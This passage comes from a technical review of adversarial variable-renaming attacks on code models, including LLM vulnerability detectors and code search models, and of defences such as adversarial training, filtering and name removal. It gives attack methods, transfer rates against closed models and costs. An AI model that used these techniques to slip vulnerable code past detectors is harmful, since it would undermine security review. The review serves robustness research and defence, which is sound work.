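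The apparent 9-point gain on Llama is much less certain, because the mean over three runs is below the surrogate's 34.66%. If the main run is one of the three, as its random seed suggests, the other two averaged about 25%. The surrogate's figure also comes from a single run, so it isn't clear which set of gradients works better on Llama.

StarCoder2's gain of about 15 points is probably real, but most attacks on the model still failed. It flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions before any attack, so it may label almost everything vulnerable, in which case a new name would rarely change its answer.

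Random renaming, which needs no weights, succeeded in 7 to 30% of cases across models. Names optimised on the surrogate succeeded in under 7% of cases on CodeAstra and StarCoder2, so optimising a name on the wrong model may work worse than choosing one at random. On Qwen and Llama they succeeded in close to 30% of cases, which is not clearly better than random renaming.

Some of these models were poor detectors even before the attack. CodeAstra flagged 69% of vulnerable functions but also 70% of harmless ones, so its answers carried almost no information about which functions were vulnerable. The attack shows that names control CodeAstra's answers, but it didn't defeat a working detector. Qwen was more selective, flagging 22% of vulnerable functions and 11% of harmless ones.

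The renaming also sometimes broke the code. When Sun and colleagues applied the surrogate's names to 1,434 functions that compile on their own, 9.1% no longer compiled because the new names clashed with names from standard headers. They count such cases as failed attacks.

In principle, an attacker with the target's weights can do at least as well as one without them, because they can also try names found with a surrogate model and keep whichever work better. But the target's gradients don't help much if the search for names gets stuck, and a search can even do worse with them than with a surrogate's, as Wang and colleagues' attack did on the code search model OASIS.

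The table measures the value of access as a whole, not of the gradient alone. The attacks that used the target's own gradients also tested candidate names on the target, while the transferred attacks never queried it during the search. An attacker could instead shortlist names with a surrogate's gradient and choose among them using the target's outputs. Sun and colleagues didn't test this combination, so it is unclear how much of the 66-point gain on Qwen requires the target's gradient.

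### Whether a larger surrogate helps

Sun and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with names computed on smaller models from the same family:

| Model used to compute the names | Success on the 32B model (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5B parameters | 6.87 |
| 1.5B parameters | 6.42 |
| 14B parameters | 26.94 |
| The 32B model itself | 92.60 |

Surrogates with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did equally poorly, roughly matching the weakest results for random renaming. The 14-billion-parameter surrogate did about four times as well. Sun and colleagues infer that a surrogate needs a minimum capacity. But they tested no size between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and ran each surrogate only once, so the results also fit a gradual improvement with size.

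The last step is the largest, although the 14B and 32B models are closely related. That relationship doesn't seem to help much, since the 14B model's names worked better on Llama, which comes from another company, than on the 32B model.

### What the weights cost to use

Optimising the attack on the 32B model took about 20 hours on one H100, a graphics processor built for AI work. Renting one at $3 an hour would cost $60, so Sun and colleagues seem too cautious in describing this as too expensive for most attackers. The attacker also runs the optimisation only once, because the same result can be used on every function. That averages about a minute of computing for each of the 1,121 functions that Qwen had correctly flagged.

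Most of that time goes on testing candidates, since a full run tests over a million renamed programs and computes far fewer gradients. Someone attacking a closed model would have to pay for each test as a query. Attacking a larger open-weight model takes more computing, because the model takes longer to run and may need several processors.

For an open-weight model, the relevant success rate is that of attacks using its own gradients, because attackers can download the weights. Success rates with a surrogate model apply to attackers who choose not to. The same is true of an unmodified open-weight model that a company runs behind a private interface, if an attacker can find out which model it is.

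### What transfer says about closed models

Names from the 14B surrogate succeeded on 31.09% of correct detections by GPT-4o (2024) and 10.62% of those by GPT-5-mini (2025). Only OpenAI can compute these models' gradients, so outsiders know only the transfer success rate, which is a lower limit on what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

Sun and colleagues also tried names computed on the 32B Qwen model against GPT-5-mini, and the success rate rose only to 13.4%. They take this as evidence that a weak surrogate doesn't explain the low rate. But both surrogates belong to one family, so names computed on them may miss the same weaknesses. Names from the 14B surrogate did even worse on CodeAstra, which was very easy to attack with its own gradients. A low transfer rate therefore can't establish that GPT-5-mini is more robust than the other models, though it may be.

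Much smaller surrogates have also produced code that misleads closed models. Zhang and colleagues used a sequence-to-sequence model with 48 million parameters to attack language models that had to choose a function's name from a list of 500. The attacks changed 44.76% of the surrogate's own predictions, 29.49% of GPT-3.5's, 22.99% of Claude 2's and 21.04% of GPT-4's. However, the attacks combined renaming with inserted code, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare them with random edits, so some of the effect may come from the inserted code regardless of the names in it.

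### When the attacker has part of the target

Many specialised models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an attacker may have the starting weights but not the final ones. CodeAstra, for example, is based on a public model from Mistral. That model might have been a better surrogate than Qwen, but Sun and colleagues don't report trying it.

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* grades transfer attacks by whether the surrogate's training data comes from the same dataset as the target's, the same domain or a different domain. The last case is the hardest for the attacker, and CodeTAE, introduced in *Exploiting the Adversarial Example Vulnerability of Transfer Learning of Source Code*, is designed for it. The attacker has access only to a public pretrained model. CodeTAE generates new identifiers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best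 candidates, and makes other changes that preserve the code's behaviour. Its reported success rates are 30 to 80% on three classification tasks.

Li and Tang got much lower rates when they used CodeTAE as a baseline, averaging about 11% on each of two tasks. They were comparing it with their own attack and may have used different settings, so the two sets of results don't show how well CodeTAE works in general. Neither set isolates the value of the pretrained weights, which would require running the same search with an unrelated surrogate.

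### Imitating the target

An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train an imitation model on the target's outputs. Chen and colleagues describe such a model as a rough white-box equivalent of the target. Its predictions should match the target's more often than an unrelated surrogate's do, at least on the task it was trained to imitate.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, tested this on OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They trained CodeT5 and CodeBERT on its answers, using 8,000 queries for code summarisation. Training took about five and a half hours on average on four A100 GPUs. They then used one of these imitation models to find the tokens that mattered most, edited the code at those tokens, and sent the edited code to text-davinci-003.

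Of up to 90 edited programs, 9.5% produced a wrong summary in all three repeated queries, compared with 0 to 1.11% for three earlier methods. But 9.5% of 90 is only eight or nine programs. Li and colleagues also didn't try the same attack with a CodeT5 that hadn't learned from the target, so the benefit of imitation is unknown.

The attack used the imitation's attention scores, which describe how strongly the model weights each token, instead of its gradients. It also made changes other than renaming. In one example it replaced `x` with `x*x/x`, which isn't equivalent because it divides by zero when `x` is 0. The experiment therefore supports using an imitation to find sensitive places in a program, but it doesn't show whether an imitation's gradients would find good names.

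### Estimating the gradient from queries

If a model returns probabilities, an attacker can try to estimate its gradient from the outside. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes how this works for images. The attacker raises one pixel $i$ by a small amount $\mu$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the outputs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \mu e_i) - f(x - \mu e_i)}{2\mu}$$

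Here $f$ is the model's output and $e_i$ is the one-hot vector for that pixel. The method needs many queries, but the attacker can then change all the pixels together using the estimated gradient.

Renaming removes most of this advantage. A public interface accepts only real text, so the attacker can't submit a program in which `array` is 1% `ttypes`. The smallest step is a complete renaming, and querying the model with the renamed program gives the real change in loss for `ttypes`, which is more useful than an estimate. But scoring 15,000 names this way takes 15,000 queries instead of one gradient computation. The same paper develops a version for text that works with whole replacements, but it concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "simple heuristics suffice" for attacking text models.

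To save queries, the attacker has to use the results for some names to predict the effects of others. The closest counterpart for code is *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023), which was tested on models including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. It represents names as points in a continuous space, uses earlier query results to predict where a better name should lie, and looks for real names nearby. This resembles moving an embedding along the gradient and taking the nearest name, except that the direction comes from past queries. The method can work only to the extent that names close together in the attacker's space have similar effects on the target.

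## How far gradients beat search that does without them

A gradient-guided attack is worth using only if it finds better names than an attacker could find with the same effort by trying names at random, copying words from a search query, or choosing names common in the training data. Most of the experiments described so far measure this advantage only roughly, because the attacks they compare also differ in other ways.

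### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only how the attack chooses names. Both attacks need to have the same kinds of change available, the same candidate names, and the same rule for keeping or rejecting a new name. CODA found more successful attacks than CARROT, but it could also rewrite loops. Candidate names matter because an attack that can use longer names has more ways to influence the model.

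The two attacks should get the same number of model runs as well. Tian and colleagues describe running the target model as the part of testing that uses the most resources, so model runs are a natural unit of effort. But a gradient attack also needs backward passes, which compute the derivatives of the loss. If the count leaves these out, a gradient attack can do more than twice as much computation as random search with the same number of trials.

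The simplest way to meet all these conditions is to keep the search procedure the same and change only its shortlist, much as *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* did for text search.

### What one gradient costs

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass (an ordinary model run), so computing one gradient, which requires both, takes about as much as three forward passes. Roughly half of the backward pass computes derivatives for the weights. An attack doesn't need those, so an implementation that skips them can bring the total closer to two forward passes.

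One gradient takes about as much computation as testing three names, and using it to rank the whole vocabulary adds little. Testing every name in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' vocabulary of 15,000 tokens would therefore take about 5,000 times as much computation as ranking them with one gradient.

That ratio exaggerates the practical advantage. Testing the top 20 names as well brings the total to 23 forward passes. A gradient-free attacker, for their part, wouldn't test the whole vocabulary. The fair rival is a random search with 23 tries. If a share $p$ of the candidate names would change the model's answer, $m$ random tries succeed with probability

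$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

If 23 names are tried at random, the chance that at least one works is 98% when one name in six works, 21% when one in 100 works, and 2% when one in 1,000 works. The gradient can therefore help most when working names are rare.

The same arithmetic gives a stricter test of DAMP. Its full search on code2vec computes three gradients and tests six names, which costs about as much as 15 forward passes. The random baseline tested only six names and left 34.1% of predictions unchanged. If every program were equally easy to attack, 15 random names would leave

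$$0.341^{15/6} \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8% unchanged. In reality, the programs that survive six tries are harder to attack than average, so more than 6.8% would survive. DAMP left 6.0%. It would still have won at equal cost, but its lead could be anything from about 1 to 28 percentage points.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' timings support the same conclusion. For 200,000 transformed programs, choosing names with code2seq's gradient took 120 minutes, and running the model on the results took another 60. The random attack tried only one name per program, but in the same three hours it could have tested three and kept the most damaging.

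### STRATA, an attack that uses long embeddings

The strongest published case against gradients is STRATA (Simple Trained Token Attack), which renames one random local variable without computing a gradient or testing any names on the model. Springer and colleagues report that it beats gradient-guided renaming on code2seq.

STRATA exploits how code2seq represents names. The model splits a name such as `maxValue` into words and adds together the embeddings of the first five. Springer and colleagues found that words that are rare in the training data have short embeddings and common words have long ones, but the most common words have short ones again.

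They explain the pattern by how informative each word is to the model. Training updates a word's embedding only when the word occurs, and about 90% of the embeddings hardly moved from their random starting values. The most common words, by contrast, appear in so many kinds of function that they provide little information about any one kind. Words of intermediate frequency have the longest embeddings.

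An attacker can therefore choose the words with the longest embeddings, which requires the model's embedding table but none of its other weights, or the most frequent words in the training data, which requires no weights. For the model trained on the smallest Java dataset, Springer and colleagues used either the 1,000 words with the longest embeddings or the 1,800 most frequent words, out of about 72,000.

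STRATA then draws a word at random from the list and repeats it five times, which produces names like `nodeNodeNodeNodeNode`. Five copies of one embedding add up to a vector five times as long, while five different embeddings partly cancel out. The first-order score multiplies an embedding's length by how well it lines up with the gradient, and STRATA maximises only the length.

Springer and colleagues lowered code2seq's F1 score from 42.5 to 31.6 with names chosen by embedding length, and to 32.8 with names chosen by frequency. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' earlier experiments, renaming a local variable with the gradient lowered the score only from 41.4 to 38.9. Springer and colleagues took the gradient results from that earlier paper instead of running both attacks on the same model, but a difference in training is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

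They also report beating the gradient attack that adds a print statement, but only the version based on length did. It removed 25.6% of the original score, compared with 24.7% for the print statement and 22.8% for names chosen by frequency.

However, the comparison is unfair in one important respect, because STRATA's names contain five words, while the gradient attack inserted a single vocabulary entry. Springer and colleagues also tested other kinds of name, but only on functions with a local variable. The F1 score on these functions was 36.9 without an attack.

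| Words chosen from | One word | Five separately drawn words | One word five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vocabulary | 38.1 | 35.0 | 31.0 |
| The longest embeddings | 36.2 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| The most frequent words | 37.2 | 28.4 | 23.1 |

When STRATA used single-word names, choosing them by length lowered the score by only 0.7 points, and choosing them by frequency raised it slightly. The gradient attack lowered code2seq's score by 2.5 points with single-word names, even though that average includes functions with no local variable to rename. The gradient therefore seems to choose better names than STRATA when both are limited to one word.

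Most of STRATA's strength comes from combining long embeddings with repetition. Repeating a completely random word five times lowered the score by 5.9 points, and repeating one with a long embedding lowered it by 15.5. Because code2seq adds the embeddings, a gradient attack could also use repetition, by finding the word with the best first-order score and repeating it. Springer and colleagues didn't test this, so their result shows that code2seq is very sensitive to repeated words but doesn't show that gradients are a poor way to choose them.

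Springer and colleagues chose the word-list sizes that gave the lowest F1 score on the test data, which favours their attack somewhat. They also tried STRATA on a bidirectional LSTM. Embedding length had the same relationship to word frequency there, but choosing words with long embeddings worked no better than choosing words at random. They suspect that the attack depends on the way code2seq adds embeddings together.

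STRATA is still useful to an attacker with little access. Word lists made from models trained on two larger Java datasets lowered the score on the same functions to 25.3 and 29.0, while the target's own list lowered it to 21.4. The attack is also fast. After about five minutes of preparation, it produced 20,000 renamed programs within seconds on a machine without a graphics card, while the gradient attack took several hours.

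Choosing a variable name by the length of its embedding can also steer the prediction. When Springer and colleagues used a word repeated five times as a variable name, that word appeared in the predicted function name 58.7% of the time if it had one of the longest embeddings, compared with an average of 2.1% across the whole vocabulary. On the model trained on the largest Java dataset, the two rates were 37.1% and 3.9%.

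### The gain in each study

The table compares each gradient attack with the closest gradient-free alternative in the same study. A higher number means a stronger attack. The rows use different measures, so their gains can't be compared directly.

| Study | Target and measure | Without gradients | With gradients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | code2vec, predictions changed (%) | 65.9 (random names) | 94.0 | 28.1 |
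| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | seq2seq, F1 points lost from renaming a local variable | 0.3 (random names) | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Srikant and colleagues | seq2seq on Python, output words changed at one random site (%) | 0 (random names) | 19.87 | 19.87 |
| CARROT | Seven classifiers, fall in performance (%) | 75.5 (MHM) | 87.2 | 11.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | CodeT5+, rise in similarity (points) | 30.91 (query words) | 38.86 | 7.95 |
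| Springer and colleagues | code2seq, F1 points lost | 10.9 (STRATA) | 2.5 | −8.4 |

Wang and colleagues' row is the cleanest test of the gradient, because they removed it from their attack and changed nothing else. Even there, the version without the gradient took much less computation, and they suggest it as an alternative for that reason.

### Why the gain varies so much

Much of the variation comes from how often random names already work. Six random names were enough to change 65.9% of code2vec's predictions, so on average at least one random name in about six must work. A better method could therefore add at most 34.1 percentage points, and DAMP added 28.1.

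In Srikant and colleagues' experiment, random names had a success rate of zero, so the attack's entire success rate counts as gain over random renaming. A low rate for random names is plausible, because the model relied little on variable names and the researchers counted single words instead of whole predictions. But a rate of exactly zero is doubtful, so the true gain is probably smaller than 19.87 points.

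The gains are also smaller against better baselines. MHM could test hundreds or thousands of renamed programs, and Wang and colleagues' gradient-free version has access to the words the victim will search for. Random names are chosen without any information about the task. In *NameTrap*, names that an AI agent wrote without gradients succeeded 2.6 times as often as random ones. Beating random names is therefore weak evidence that a gradient attack would beat a well-designed attack without gradients.

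### Black-box renaming in 2025 and 2026

Recent black-box attacks use much better search methods than the random baselines in the table. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) introduced ITGen, which represents each version of a program as a string of bits and searches with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, including failed attempts, and uses it to pick the next version to test. The statistical model partly replaces the gradient by predicting which untested changes are promising. Across nine models of code, ITGen's average success rate was 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than that of another black-box attack, BeamAttack.

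To find which parts of such attacks matter, Wen and colleagues benchmarked three sources of candidate names, six ways to rank variables and seven search algorithms on four tasks and three pretrained models. In one example, renaming `count` to `nil` made a model classify a program as a solution to a different programming problem. A genetic algorithm that used names chosen to keep the embedding of the whole program similar was the best single algorithm in 7 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Combining a genetic algorithm with the nearest-neighbour search that learns from earlier queries outperformed ALERT by up to 22.57%.

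STRIKE, the attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, combines renaming with structural edits by a language model. On clone detection, it succeeded in 35.50% of cases on average over three models, compared with 24.55% for CODA and 20.65% for ITGen. Renaming contributed more to STRIKE's success than the structural edits did. On CodeBERT, its success rate averaged 76.95% over three tasks, but fell to 63.04% without the structural edits and to 28.89% without the renaming.

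All three papers compare their attacks with other black-box attacks. STRIKE's four baselines are ALERT, BeamAttack, ITGen and CODA, none of which uses the target's gradient. The closest comparison with gradient methods is CODA's earlier win over CARROT, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of how names are chosen. It is therefore unclear whether the best black-box search now matches a gradient-guided one.

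The experiment would be easy to run because STRIKE's main targets, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, all have public weights. For a program with five identifiers, STRIKE's first renaming step can take 150 model runs, 30 for each identifier. A researcher could replace each identifier's candidates with the 30 ranked highest by the gradient, or use the gradient to decide which of the existing 150 to test first. Either way, each gradient would add about as much computation as three model runs. STRIKE used about 906 queries per program when attacking CodeBERT on clone detection, which leaves plenty of room to reduce the number of queries.

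### Whether white-box results matter

Researchers who study black-box attacks often argue that white-box ones are impractical. Wen and colleagues note that large code models such as Copilot usually run on a company's servers, where outsiders can't see the parameters. For someone attacking such a service, the number of queries matters more than the amount of computation, and a method like ITGen is more relevant than DAMP.

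The argument for white-box tests is that they estimate the worst case better. A model is robust on a program only if no allowed renaming changes its prediction. An attack tests a tiny fraction of the possible renamings, so the share of predictions that survive it is an upper limit on robustness. On the same code2vec model, switching from random names to DAMP lowered that limit from 34.1% to 6.0%. The objection that white-box attacks need access to the weights doesn't apply to a company testing its own model.

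A weaker test can make a model look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+ partly on attacked snippets. Afterward, snippets made to attack the original model raised similarity by only 4.00 points, but a new attack using the fine-tuned model's own gradients raised it by 34.70 points.

A gradient attack doesn't necessarily find the worst case either. Springer and colleagues tested a code2seq model that had learned to resist gradient-chosen names. Its F1 score was 36.7 without an attack, 34.2 under the gradient attack, and only 24.0 under STRATA, a gradient-free attack. A developer who wants a realistic estimate of the worst case should run both kinds of attack and count a prediction as robust only if it survives all of them.

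## Training models against gradient-chosen names

Developers can defend a model by training it on the renamings that fool it, a method called adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss on programs as people wrote them. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after the worst renaming:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x, y)} \; \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

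Here $x$ is a training program, $y$ is its correct label, and $R(x)$ is the set of its valid renamings, including the original. Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.1 on a program but 3.0 after the worst renaming, while another gives 0.3 and 0.5. The first set is better under ordinary training, which minimizes the loss on the original program, but the second is better under adversarial training, which minimizes the worst loss over $R(x)$.

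In practice, training alternates between the two problems. An attack first searches for a renaming that raises the loss while the weights are held fixed. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the renamed program. Because this step changes the weights, a different name may now raise the loss the most, so the attack has to run again the next time the program appears in training.

### Why a cheap attack suits training

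The attack runs on every program in every pass through the training data, so the amount of computation it needs matters far more than when attacking a single program. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A black-box search like STRIKE, which used about 906 model runs per program in one test, would make each step take roughly 300 times as much computation.

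Yefet and colleagues instead used a single step of DAMP's untargeted search and trained on the original and renamed programs together, minimising the sum of their losses. They report that this made training about three times slower, as one would expect from computing three gradients, one to choose the name and one for each of the two programs. An implementation could save some of this time by taking the name's gradient from the backward pass it already runs on the original program.

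A single gradient step often misses the worst name. The training loss is then lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the model is robust.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of names

A cheaper variant never returns to a real name. It moves the variable's embedding $e$ by a small vector $\delta$ and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x, y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, e + \delta, y)$$

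To first order, the worst $\delta$ points along the gradient $g$ and has length $\varepsilon$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon \|g\|$. Training therefore penalises large gradients and flattens the loss around each name, and it does not require searching the vocabulary.

The moved embedding rarely corresponds to a real name, but this matters less in training than in an attack, because a training example doesn't have to be a real program.

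Choosing $\varepsilon$ for training is difficult. In the earlier worked example, `items` is 0.63 away from `array` and `ttypes` is 2.83 away. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the model trains only on points that no renaming can produce, and a flat loss near `array` doesn't guarantee a low loss at `ttypes`. With $\varepsilon = 2.83$, the model has to give the same answer for all four names and every point between them, so it can hardly use the name. The experiments below all train on real programs, so they don't show whether a value in between works well.

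### Early results on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared several defences on code2vec. The table gives the F1 score without an attack and the share of correct predictions that stayed correct after DAMP's renaming.

| Defence | F1 | Untargeted (%) | Targeted at `run` (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00 | 51.52 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 94.48 |
| Finetuning on renamed programs | 85.12 | 13.59 | 68.94 |
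| Filtering out the oddest name | 97.92 | 74.35 | 96.49 |
| Hiding variable names at test time | 79.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Training and testing without them | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |

Adversarial training raised untargeted robustness from 6.00% to 68.80%. It also cut the average success rate of targeted attacks across the ten labels from 38.5% to 7.2%. For `mergeFrom`, the easiest target, the success rate fell from 89.6% to 1.1%.

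The drop in accuracy is probably smaller than the five points in the table. Yefet and colleagues measured F1 only on functions that the original model had named correctly, so the original scores 100 by definition. This leaves out any functions that a retrained model names correctly and the original did not. Even an undefended model that they retrained with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries scored only 98.99.

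Finetuning did much worse. Yefet and colleagues trained the model normally, then made one pass through the training data using only renamed programs. Robustness reached only 13.59%, and F1 fell further than it did with adversarial training. The single pass may have damaged what the model had learned from ordinary code without fixing the weakness, because it was too short. Finetuning also made one attack easier, raising its success rate from 22.4% to 43.4% when the attacker added an unused variable to make the model predict `run`.

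The filter needs no retraining. It measures how far each variable's embedding is from the average embedding of the other names and constants in the function. If the most distant variable is more than 2.7 away, the filter replaces its name with an "unknown" symbol. This plausibly works well against DAMP because the first-order score favours long embeddings, which tend to lie far from the average. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also hide more harmless names.

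However, Yefet and colleagues measured the 74.35% against an attacker who could see the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could discard the candidate names it would remove and choose the best of the rest. The filter also hides at most one variable, so renaming two might get past it. Its protection was uneven even without such countermeasures. Against attacks aimed at `load`, it raised the share of surviving predictions only from 55.65% to 60.27%.

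### How much the gradient adds to training

In experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, training with random names provided much of the benefit of adversarial training. They trained sequence-to-sequence and code2seq models against a single transformation, choosing the name it uses either at random or with the gradient. They also tried plain data augmentation, which adds one randomly transformed copy of each program. The table gives F1 scores averaged over their four datasets, all under an attack that applies one transformation with a gradient-chosen name.

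| Training | seq2seq, no attack | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, no attack | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.3 | 19.7 | 39.4 | 22.2 |
| Data augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, random names | 39.1 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Adversarial, gradient-chosen names | 39.1 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 28.1 |

Training with random names improved seq2seq's performance under attack about three quarters as much as training with gradient-chosen names did, and code2seq's about half as much. Choosing names by gradient rather than at random added roughly three F1 points for each model. These scores cover all eight transformations, so they don't isolate the benefit against renaming alone.

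Adversarial training also raised seq2seq's accuracy on unmodified code by an average of 5.8 points, whereas code2vec lost accuracy. Training with random names produced the same gain, so the gain doesn't come from using the gradient to choose names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on only 150,000 functions per dataset, and extra variety may help more with so little data than with the millions of methods used to train code2vec.

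Code2seq became less robust than seq2seq, although it started out more accurate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree, and one transformation can change several paths at once.

Training against five transformations in sequence would be far too slow, but training against a single transformation also helped models resist five-step attacks. On one Java dataset, the five-step attack cut the F1 score of the normally trained seq2seq model from 32.3 to 9.8, but cut that of the adversarially trained model only from 37.8 to 29.7.

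Srikant and colleagues tested whether a stronger attack during training makes a model more robust. They trained one seq2seq model against gradient-chosen names at random sites and another against their own best attack, which also chooses the site and smooths the loss. The table gives the success rates of three attacks that each change one site, measured per word of the function name.

| Trained against | Random site (%) | Chosen site (%) | Chosen site with smoothing (%) |
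|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Random sites | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Chosen sites with smoothing | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

Training with random sites cut the strongest attack's success rate from 30.25% to 19.11%, and training with optimised sites cut it to 13.75%. The better attack was therefore also more effective for training, though it requires many more gradient computations. The two attacks differ in both site choice and smoothing, so the table doesn't show which of them helped.

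Oddly, training the model against the random-site attack reduced that same attack's success by less than two points. Attack success counts only words that the model originally got right, so these figures don't measure how the training affected accuracy on unmodified code.

CARROT's training method runs the attack less often, periodically generating successful attacks and adding them to the training set. This saves computation, but the model then trains on attacks against its earlier weights. Robustness reportedly rose to 5.3 times its original level on average, and to 13.8 times for an LSTM that identifies which problem a program solves. The method reportedly did 1.7 times as well as the same training with MHM, the attack without gradients. But multiples can make small gains look large when the starting point is low. For example, a rise from 1% to 5.3% is the same multiple as a rise from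 15% to 79.5%.

### Why the attack has to be recomputed

A defended model has different weights, so names chosen for the original model may no longer be the most damaging. Wang and colleagues finetuned two versions of CodeT5+, one of which resisted old attacks but not fresh ones. They trained both to rank the correct snippet for a query above snippets modified to attack that query. The "mixed" version was also trained on ordinary search data. Recall at 5 is the share of queries for which the correct snippet appears in the top five results.

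| Model | Recall at 5 (%) | Rise in similarity, old attack | Rise in similarity, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 39.90 | – |
| Robust-only finetuning | 42.6 | −22.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed finetuning | 89.4 | 4.00 | 34.70 |

Mixed finetuning removed 90% of the problem, as measured by the old attack, without reducing search quality. But a fresh attack on the finetuned model was only 13% weaker than the attack on the original model. Attacks transferred from another model, OASIS, would have been just as misleading a test as the old attack, since they raised similarity by only 4.42 points.

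Wang and colleagues don't report making new attacked snippets as the weights changed during finetuning. If they used a fixed set, they solved the inner maximisation only for the starting weights, and the model could learn to recognise those snippets without becoming less sensitive to names in general. The fresh names computed on the mixed model also still worked on undefended models, raising similarity by 29.93 points on Nomic-embed-code and 22.61 on Voyage-code-3.

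Robust-only finetuning held the fresh attack to 7.14 points, but it cut recall at 5 by more than half, making the model nearly useless for search. Old attacks now lowered similarity by 22.70 points, so the model seems to have learned to give lower scores to snippets that look attacked, perhaps because their names copy words from the query. The fresh attack still included the reward for resembling the query, which may weaken the attack on this model and make the model look more robust than it is. A fairer test would remove the reward or tune its weight again.

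Testing a defence requires more than recomputing the gradient. The attacker in the test should know how the defence works and adapt the search to it, including to any filter in front of the model. The test should also include gradient-free attacks like STRATA, because training can make a model's gradients less useful for finding damaging names without making those names harmless.

### Defending a language model

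Finetuning made a language model more susceptible to renaming attacks in experiments by Sun and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to detect vulnerabilities using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data contained ordinary vulnerable functions, harmless functions, and vulnerable functions modified by five kinds of attack. One kind renamed an identifier, and the others inserted comments or other text that doesn't affect the program. They then computed new attacks on the finetuned model.

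The success rate of fresh renaming attacks rose from 43.49% to 89.56%. Even without an attack, the model flagged only 24.72% of vulnerable functions, down from 31.04%. By these figures, the share of vulnerable functions it still caught after renaming fell from about 17.5% to 2.6%.

The result after finetuning comes from a single run, so the exact increase is uncertain. But the 46-point rise is about four times the spread between runs before finetuning, so it is unlikely to be chance.

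The same training worked very well against some of the other attacks, such as inserting comments, where the success rate of fresh attacks fell from 42.01% to 0.16%. But the share of detections that survived all five kinds of attack rose only from 0.13% to 3.88%, because an attacker can choose whichever kind works. Sun and colleagues suggest that finetuning made the model more sensitive to variable names. One possible reason is that most modified examples contained inserted text, so the model could learn to treat such text as a warning sign without learning to ignore names.

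Another defence, the defensive form of randomised smoothing, needs no training. It makes five copies of the program, randomly renames up to two identifiers in each, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. It reduced the success rate of renaming attacks from 43.49% to 34.57% on Llama, from 85.41% to 82.71% on CodeAstra, and from 16.27% to 14.63% on StarCoder2.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack's names withstand small random changes, but the defence may fail only because most copies keep the attacker's name. If a function has ten identifiers and each copy renames two, each copy has a 20% chance of replacing the attacker's name. The chance that at least three of the five copies replace it is about 6%. Renaming every identifier in every copy would always remove the attacker's name, but also all the useful names.

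### Removing names altogether

Changing variable names can't affect a model that doesn't receive them as input. If a tool replaces every variable with the same placeholder before the model processes the program, two programs that differ only in their variable names become identical, so the model's output must be the same for both. This holds however strong the renaming attack is, and nothing needs to be recomputed.

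Hiding variable names from code2vec only at test time reduced its F1 from 100 to 79.98. Hiding them during training as well gave an F1 of 90.40 and made the model completely robust to variable renaming. Adversarial training gave an F1 4.58 points higher, but with 68.80% robustness.

Using one placeholder for every variable also hides which occurrences belong to the same variable. Numbering the variables in order of appearance, as `var0`, `var1` and so on, would keep that information and be equally robust to renaming. Yefet and colleagues didn't test this version, which might avoid part of the accuracy loss.

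The protection covers only the names that the tool removes. Srikant and colleagues' model trained with placeholders for variables and parameters was still about as easy to attack, since the attacker could change field names and insert code. Removing more kinds of names would block more attacks but also discard more information. A code search model, for example, must connect the words in a query to the code, and names are often the best way to do that. A strong model may still lose only a little accuracy, since Voyage-code-3 could find most C and C++ functions even when their identifiers were random.
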